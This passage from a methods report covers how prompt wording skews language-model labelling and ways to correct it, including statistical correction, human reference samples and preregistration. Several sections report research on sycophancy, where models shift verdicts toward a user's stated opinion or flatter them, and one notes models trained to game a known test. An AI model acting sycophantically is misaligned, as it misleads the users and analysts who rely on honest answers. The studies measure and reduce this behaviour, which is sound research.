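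The same paper tested two remedies on the contentious questions. One was the instruction "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." It reduced the effect in some models but never eliminated it, and it helped least when the user sounded certain. It made Llama more sycophantic and Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user.

The other remedy gave the model ten worked examples and had it answer five questions in writing: (1) what the user's statement suggests and what the model's own view is, (2) what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, (3) which side is more plausible from general knowledge, (4) what it would answer if it ignored the user, and (5) what its final answer is. The table shows average scores when the user sounded certain.

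| Model | No remedy | Five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

This worked well for four of the six models and partly for Gemma. It over-corrected Haiku, mostly when the user sounded less certain. At the middle level of certainty, Haiku's score fell from about zero to −0.24. The worked examples don't obviously explain this, because five of them end by agreeing with the user and five by disagreeing.

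The experiment can't show that considering the opposite view caused the improvement. Without the five questions, models had to answer in a single token, so the remedy also let them reason before answering. Testing ordinary step-by-step reasoning as well would have separated the two effects.

### Asking instead of stating

Rewriting the user's statement is another option. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and wrote ten matching statements for each. The statements varied in how certain the user sounded, whether they began with "I" or "the user", and which side they took. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied in 150–200 words, and two judge models scored each reply for five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement.

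Replies to questions scored near zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on average, and their scores rose with the user's certainty. Part of this gap is almost unavoidable, because a question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The gap therefore doesn't show how often the model changed its answer to the underlying question, which is what would matter for a label.

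The remedies provide better evidence because they all start from the same kind of statement. The table gives regression estimates in log odds, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

| What happened to the statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Model answered it directly | 1.13 |
| Model answered "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| Model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
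| Another model turned it into a question first | −0.55 |

The instruction helped in the study by Dubois and colleagues but was unreliable in *SWAY*, possibly because the studies measured different things. Dubois and colleagues counted flattery, while *SWAY* counted only verdicts, and a model can follow an instruction to stop flattering people without changing its verdict.

The best result came when the answering model never saw the user's opinion. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) reached a similar conclusion for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Telling GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to ignore the applicant's race and gender partly reduced the favouring of particular groups, but it moved the models' answers further from those they gave without that information. Showing a model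 the answer of a copy that had never seen the information worked much better. An analyst who controls the shared prompt can more simply delete the opinion.

Turning a statement into a question doesn't make it neutral, however. "I'm certain this is a climate project" becomes "Is this a climate project?", which still names one answer. The prompt in the humanities grants case was already a question, so this change would have left "at all" in place. An analyst should rewrite the prompt as a choice between stated alternatives and check the threshold separately.

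The method also needs testing on tasks more like data labelling. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own researchers' work, lists prompts with a factually correct answer and prompts written by people among the settings for future work.

### Adding the opposite wording

Some prompts lean without stating anyone's opinion. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied how positive and negative wording changes the social bias in models' answers. They define

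framing disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording

The BBQ benchmark describes two people from different social groups and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is "Unknown", and a positive bias score means the model's answers follow the stereotype. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13 with positive wording and 28 with negative wording. Pooling the two would hide most of the problem, because their average is only about 7.

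Existing prompts that tell models to be fair often lowered average bias but left the gap between wordings. Lim and colleagues instead have the model answer a question, rewrite the question with the opposite wording, write a short guideline for answering both versions consistently, and revise its answer. Across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method reduced framing disparity on BBQ by 92% and bias by 93%.

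When the researchers added the steps one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B, revising the answer and writing a guideline produced most of the reduction in bias. Adding the opposite wording then cut the disparity for disability from 3.4 to 0.2 but hardly changed the disparities for gender and race.

"Unknown" was the right answer to every BBQ question in these tests, so a method that only made models more cautious would also score well. In the funder's pipeline, extra caution could move clear climate projects into a "too short to tell" category. The method also takes four calls per record, or 40,000 for the full batch, so it makes more sense to use it only on the records that flip in a paired test.

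### Asking for agreement with both sides

A model may agree with a user out of sycophancy or because it would favor the same answer anyway. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) separates the two cases by stating each side of a topic in a separate conversation. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed when the user said that movies are better, which indicates a stable preference for books rather than sycophancy.

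The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to share its opinion, not a balanced analysis. On seven of 25 topics, including cats and dogs, the model agreed with both sides an average of 93% of the time. With a neutral prompt that only asked whether it agreed with the statement, that figure fell to 5% on the same topics. The neutral prompt also dropped the words "I think", so the casual tone may not explain the whole difference. Still, analysts who write casual prompts have some reason to try a plainer version.

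A low rate of agreement isn't automatically good for labelling. A model can reasonably reject both "cats are better" and "dogs are better", but not both "this is a climate project" and "this is not a climate project". The analyst should therefore count records where the model says "no" to both statements as well as records where it says "yes" to both.

Buchan also used the test to evaluate a remedy that altered the model's internal activity to make it less agreeable. The change cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test containing only false claims would not have detected the drop in agreement with true ones.

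### What a stable prompt can still get wrong

A model that ignores everything the user tells it would pass a paired wording test, and attempts to reduce sycophancy can push models in that direction. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but it also became 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing real evidence. Training models to both resist pressure and respond to evidence still led to a trade-off in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

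The analyst can check whether the remedy has made the model unresponsive to evidence by adding evidence to some records. If they add "The project spends 90% of its budget on cutting emissions" to 20 descriptions labelled "other", nearly all of those labels should change. *SWAY* includes a similar check on Claude Sonnet with the five questions. Evidence for a claim raised agreement from about 43% to 58%, and evidence against it lowered agreement to about 30%, so that model still responded to evidence.

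A person or a model has to judge whether two free-text replies mean the same thing, and a model judge may share the bias under test. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, were also among the three models tested, and Claude gave clearly higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5 to the same replies. Using both judges reveals where they disagree but not the biases they share. Fixed labels avoid this problem because ordinary code can compare them.

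A developer can also train a model to pass a well-known test. *SWAY* warns that models trained to score well might learn to hedge or always disagree. But training can also have broader effects. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded models separately for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the context. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a benchmark with a form of pressure that the training hadn't included. An analyst can't tell from one test phrase which kind of training a model has had, so it is safer to take phrases from colleagues' real drafts and change them from time to time.

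The paired test also can't detect a fault that all the versions share. If the draft, the mirror image and the neutral version all asked whether a project related "at all" to climate, the labels might hardly differ between versions, and all three totals would be too high. Even with sound wording, a model can be consistently wrong. Every prompt Kotte tried led to a large underestimate of the share of tweets opposing abortion. The strict score that Kim and colleagues use would catch such errors, but it requires correct answers, and the funder has none for its 10,000 projects. In the example, 164 of the 200 sampled projects kept the same label in every version, and the analyst won't know how many of those labels are wrong until people read some of those projects too.

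## Human checks, statistical correction and advance commitment

The analyst can correct the funder's total if people label a few hundred of the 10,000 projects, chosen at random. These labelled projects are called a reference sample, and the analyst uses them to measure the model's errors. For example, the funder could draw 500 projects and have two members of staff read them.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

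The sample has to be random because the analyst will assume that the model errs as often in the full batch as in the sample. The balanced sample that Fang and colleagues recommend for judging prompts would therefore give the wrong correction. If half the sample were climate projects, the model would label 59% of it "yes" under the earlier leading prompt (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.80), an excess of 9 points. In the full batch, where the true rate is 10%, it labels 27.8% "yes", an excess of almost 18 points. Subtracting only 9 points would leave an estimate of 18.8%.

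The readers shouldn't see the model's answers. Fang and colleagues list a cheaper option in which a strong model, preferably not the one under test, drafts the labels and people verify them. Using a different model helps, but a tired reader can still accept a wrong label because the reason given for it is fluent. If the drafts came from the leading prompt and readers accepted a third of its false "yes" labels, they would estimate the true rate at about 16%, and the corrected total would match that estimate.

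Readers also need to be asked the question that the manager thinks the table answers. If the analyst gives them the model's prompt, and that prompt asks about any link to climate "at all", they will count faint links just as the model did. The two sets of labels will then agree, but the total will still be too high. If readers get a proper definition instead, their labels can show that the model's threshold is too low, which a paired wording test would miss.

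Finally, the analyst shouldn't use the sample to improve the prompt. Suppose they notice five mislabelled flood defences in it and add a rule that fixes those five. The sample now has a lower error rate than the full batch, so the correction will be too small. Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the human labels into 10–20% for exploring prompts, 40–60% for choosing between them and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 500 labels, that would leave only 100–150 for the correction. It would be better to develop the prompt on a separate set and keep all 500 for the correction.

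### The simplest correction

The analyst measures how far the model's rate exceeds the human rate in the sample, then subtracts that excess from the model's rate on all records:

corrected rate = model's rate on all records − (model's rate in sample − human rate in sample)

Suppose the model, given the leading prompt, labels 27.8% of all projects "yes". In the sample of 500, it labels 142 projects "yes", while the readers label 52 "yes". The excess is 90 out of 500, or 18 percentage points. Subtracting that from 27.8% gives a corrected rate of 9.8%.

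*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to introduce a more general method. The formula is unbiased however bad the model's labels are. If the prompt's wording inflates the total, it inflates the excess in the sample by the same amount on average, so the two errors cancel.

The wording still affects how precise the answer is. Where n is the size of the sample and N is the number of records in the full batch, the standard error is

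√(variance of (model's label − human label) / n + variance of model's label / N)

Using the error rates from the earlier example, this gives:

| Estimate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 1.3 points | 500 |
| Neutral prompt, corrected | 1.1 points | about 750 |
| Leading prompt, corrected | 1.8 points | about 280 |

With the leading prompt, the funder would get a better estimate by discarding all 10,000 model labels and using only the 500 human ones. The analyst has to estimate the excess from the sample, and that estimate varies more by chance when the model makes more errors. The model mislabels about 28 of the 500 projects with the neutral prompt and about 91 with the leading prompt.

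Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by letting the data decide how much to trust the model:

corrected rate = human rate in sample + w × (model's rate on all records − model's rate in sample)

Setting the weight w to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. In the funder's case, the best weight is about 0.62 for the neutral prompt and 0.33 for the leading one. With these weights, the standard errors fall to 0.9 and 1.2 points, so even the leading prompt's labels become slightly useful. In practice, the analyst has to estimate w from the sample, and the result is guaranteed to be no worse than using human labels alone only when the sample is large.

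No form of statistical correction fixes individual labels. The corrected total may be 10%, but the table still contains 1,800 projects with a false "yes", and a manager who moves every "yes" project into the climate budget will move those too. For the humanities grants, a correction would have given a better count of DEI projects but left every grant on the list.

### Choosing which records people read

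A simple random sample can waste effort, since most of the funder's projects are clearly not about climate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow other samples as long as the analyst knows each record's chance of selection and no chance is zero. Their method is called design-based supervised learning. A second, simpler model learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the record. Each record that people read then gets an adjusted label:

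adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Records that nobody read keep the prediction as their label. Suppose a project had a 5% chance of selection, the prediction was 0.35, and the reader said "yes", which counts as 1. Its adjusted label is 0.35 + (1 − 0.35)/0.05 = 13.35. That value makes no sense for a single project, but the project also stands in for 19 similar ones that nobody read, so the adjusted labels have the right average. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression on them.

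The funder could use this freedom to draw 250 projects from the 2,780 that the leading prompt labelled "yes" and 250 from the 7,220 it labelled "no". The standard error would fall to about 0.9 points, half that of the simple correction, because readers would spend more of their time on the doubtful "yes" labels and less on the "no" labels, which are nearly all correct.

The method was designed for regressions, where even accurate labels can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals calculated without accounting for the errors contained the true value only 40% of the time.

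In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) go further and send people the records that the model probably got wrong. Their method, confidence-driven inference, asks the model for a label and then for the probability that the label is correct. As human labels come in, a separate program learns how the stated confidence relates to the actual errors, and is more likely to select records with larger expected errors. The estimate corrects for these unequal chances of selection and includes a tuned weight like the one in *PPI++*. In tests on politeness, stance and media bias, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25%.

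A leading prompt could reduce that saving. Casanova and colleagues found that models' stated confidence hardly changed when they received a definition from the wrong dataset, so a model may be just as confident in the false labels that a prompt's wording produces. People would then read the wrong records. The estimate would remain unbiased but be less precise.

| Method | Which records people label | What it assumes | What it estimates |
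|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample | The sample and the full batch come from the same population, and the prompt was fixed beforehand | Averages, quantiles and regression coefficients |
| Design-based supervised learning | Any sample with known, non-zero chances | The records of interest are available when people do the labelling | Regression coefficients, including simple shares |
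| Confidence-driven inference | Mostly records the model is likely to get wrong | Known, non-zero chances; good confidence scores help but aren't required | Averages, shares and regression coefficients |

None of the three assumes that the model is accurate. But in their basic forms, they don't let the funder use this year's sample to correct for the model's errors on next year's projects, because those errors may be different. They also treat the human labels as correct.

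Free software exists for all three. Fang and colleagues point out that the main Python package for prediction-powered inference corrects errors only when the label is the outcome of the analysis, while the R package for design-based supervised learning can handle a label used as a predictor. For example, the label is a predictor when an analyst wants to know whether climate projects overrun their budgets.

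### Twenty-one remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues compared two of these methods with simpler options, using the datasets and hypotheses from their study of LLM hacking. They chose records for human labelling at random, by the model's lowest stated confidence, or by predicted error. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with uncorrected model labels for the remaining records, or applied a correction. Using human labels alone gives three remedies, one for each way of choosing records. The other two uses also need a language model, which the team picked at random, by default (GPT-4o) or by its performance on the human-labelled records, giving 18 more remedies.

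Baumann and colleagues found a false-positive rate of around 10% when they used just 100 human labels and no model, and 30–38% when they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels. They conclude that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels. This is true when the model labels are uncorrected, but correcting them with confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

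A test that never finds anything has a false-positive rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a method works. In the same study, random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time but missed 93% of the real differences. Suppose climate projects make up 20% of coastal projects and 10% of inland ones. An analyst with human labels for 50 coastal and 50 inland projects would miss this difference about 70% of the time.

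The corrections have the same weakness. They raised the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix. The earlier coastal example shows why. The model's labels produced a false gap of 4.5 points with a standard error of 0.7. The simple correction, with 250 human labels from each group, removes the false gap on average but raises the standard error to about 2.5 points. A real gap of 4.5 points would then be statistically significant less than half the time. The uncorrected analysis seemed able to detect small differences only because it left out the uncertainty about the model's errors.

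When all kinds of wrong conclusions are counted, 1,000 human labels alone had the lowest risk, about 20%, compared with 31% for GPT-4o's labels without any remedy. This seems to contradict the theory, which says that a well-tuned correction should be at least as precise as human labels alone. There are a few possible reasons. The theory is about large samples, and the analyst has to estimate the weight and the pattern of errors from the same few labels. Design-based supervised learning, one of the two corrections tested, also has no tuned weight. Finally, the team counted whether a result fell on the same side of the significance threshold as the result from the full human-labelled data, which isn't quite the same as measuring precision.

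The 20% figure may also be too optimistic for a pipeline like the funder's, because Baumann and colleagues included tasks where the human labels covered up to 70% of the dataset. A sample that large will usually lead to the same conclusion as the full data, but the funder's 1,000 labels would cover only 10%.

Choosing the model by its performance on the human-labelled records reduced the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. The method used to select records for people to read made little difference, which is less encouraging than the result Gligorić and colleagues reported.

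Baumann and colleagues suggest using the uncorrected mix when missing a real effect would be worse than a false positive. That is risky advice if the prompt might be leading, because replacing 500 of the funder's 10,000 labels with correct ones would lower the leading prompt's total only from 27.8% to 26.9%.

### Committing before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that statistical corrections don't stop an analyst from trying prompts until one gives the desired result. The analyst can correct the results of ten prompts with the same human labels, then report only the significant one.

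Researchers in other fields limit this with preregistration, a public, dated commitment to a method before the results can be seen. It works because the data don't exist yet. With a language model and an archive of documents, the analyst can run everything in private, find a prompt that works, and then "preregister" it. Thomas and colleagues get around this by requiring a model that doesn't exist yet:

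1. Develop the prompt and the analysis on current models.
2. Publish the exact prompt, settings, statistical test and rules for unusable answers, together with a rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model.
4. Run the plan on it and report the result.

They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models decided whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before any chatbot that could write one was widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so models should pick the second about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a run as a hack if its result passed a fixed threshold, then checked whether the same combination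 also passed the threshold with the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% written by AI | 50% lower on the second day |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Usable runs that reached it | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

The food-diary result is weaker than it looks. A model guessing at random would reach the threshold of 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so many of these "hacks" may be luck, which wouldn't be expected to repeat on another model. The hacks succeeded again on the next model 27% of the time, close to the 24% of all runs that passed the threshold. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a statistically significant result would need 59%, which only two runs reached. They deliberately set the threshold lower to detect small shifts.

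The peer reviews are more informative because any "AI" label is an error. Here 26% of hacks carried over to the next model, while 12% of all runs passed the threshold, so a prompt that produced a false result on one model was more likely than average to do so on the next. Ten of the 23 hacks came from leading prompts, which asked the model to consider evidence that AI had written the review, presented polished or generic wording as a possible sign of AI, or called the detection method promising. Eight of these ten failed on the next model. Another 11 hacks came from giving the model ten reviews at once, which favours neither answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it saw them one at a time, but 11–13% when it saw them in batches.

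Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the true share that fail could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Only one of the seven used leading wording. The other six were food-diary runs that used the plain prompt under different settings.

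Waiting for a newer model isn't enough unless the analyst also commits in advance. Grok 4.20 could be hacked with five combinations, most of which hadn't worked on GPT 5.4, and an analyst free to search would have found them. When the team picked combinations strategically, for example by taking whichever had hacked the most models so far, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of the hacks. The protocol also didn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the food diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the same model did.

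Committing to a future model delays the analysis. Someone who registered a plan on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next model. They would also have to accept a model they had never tried, which might not work. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, produced no usable results on the food diaries. The plan therefore needs rules for rejecting a model, such as a maximum share of invalid answers, and an outsider must be able to apply them. An analyst could also register several plans and publish only the one that succeeds. Some registries make this harder by flagging near-duplicate plans or eventually making every plan public.

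A more basic limit is that the protocol catches only wording that exploits the quirks of one model. The question "Does this project relate at all to climate change?" sets a low threshold instead of exploiting a quirk, and a better model will probably apply that threshold more faithfully. The total would be too high on both the old model and the next one, and public registration would make it look more credible. Readers could at least see the wording, and a reference sample would reveal the excess.

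Organisations that process new records every month can use ordinary preregistration, because their future data don't exist yet. This is simpler than waiting for a new model. The funder, for example, could publish its prompt before next year's applications arrive.

### Records, reports and a second person

Much of the published guidance is about keeping records. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to log every request automatically, with the full prompt, the model, its settings and its output. Baumann and colleagues want authors to release both the human and the model labels and to report every combination of model and prompt they tested, which they can't do without a log.

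Researchers disagree about how much protection such reporting gives. Baumann and colleagues favour showing the results from all reasonable prompts and models instead of a single result. Thomas and colleagues reply that the analyst still decides which ones to run and report, so a reassuring set of results can be as selective as a single one. They also cite evidence that checklists have limited effect because they rely on authors to report on themselves. Both points are fair and suggest that the log should come from software the analyst can't easily edit, as it does in Meta's audits of agent sessions.

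*From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop*, an article in Communications of the ACM, proposes a check on the person writing the prompt. At least two researchers first agree on what a good answer looks like, without trying to improve the prompt. They judge a set of answers separately, discuss where they disagree and repeat until they mostly agree. They revise the prompt only after this, again judging the answers separately. The order matters because someone who edits the prompt first may lower their standards to fit what the model can do, or raise the count to what they expected.

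In one demonstration, two researchers wanted a model to rewrite questions into relevant and varied new versions. They needed three rounds to agree on what those words meant. About half of the model's output then met the standard, and after further revisions at least 80% did. The article estimates that the method costs at least three times as much as ordinary prompt writing. It doesn't compare the results with those of one person working alone, so the demonstrations show that the method is workable but not that the second person reduces bias.

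| Advice | Who gives it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log every prompt and output | Fang and colleagues | No test of whether it changes what analysts do |
| Report every wording tried | Baumann and colleagues | Indirect: wrong results were harder to produce when several combinations had to agree |
| Keep separate labels for developing and evaluating a prompt | Fang and colleagues | Follows from statistical theory; no trial with analysts |
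| Develop the prompt with a second person | *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science* | Two demonstrations without a comparison group |
| Fix the prompt and analysis in advance | Baumann and colleagues; Thomas and colleagues | Tested for future models on two tasks |

Most of the untested advice takes little effort to follow, so an analyst has little reason to wait for experiments before keeping a log. Adding a second person takes more effort, and the choice of person probably matters. Fox and Cavanaugh, for example, were both looking for grants to cancel. The funder's analyst would do better to ask someone from the water programme, who stands to lose projects whenever the climate count is too high.
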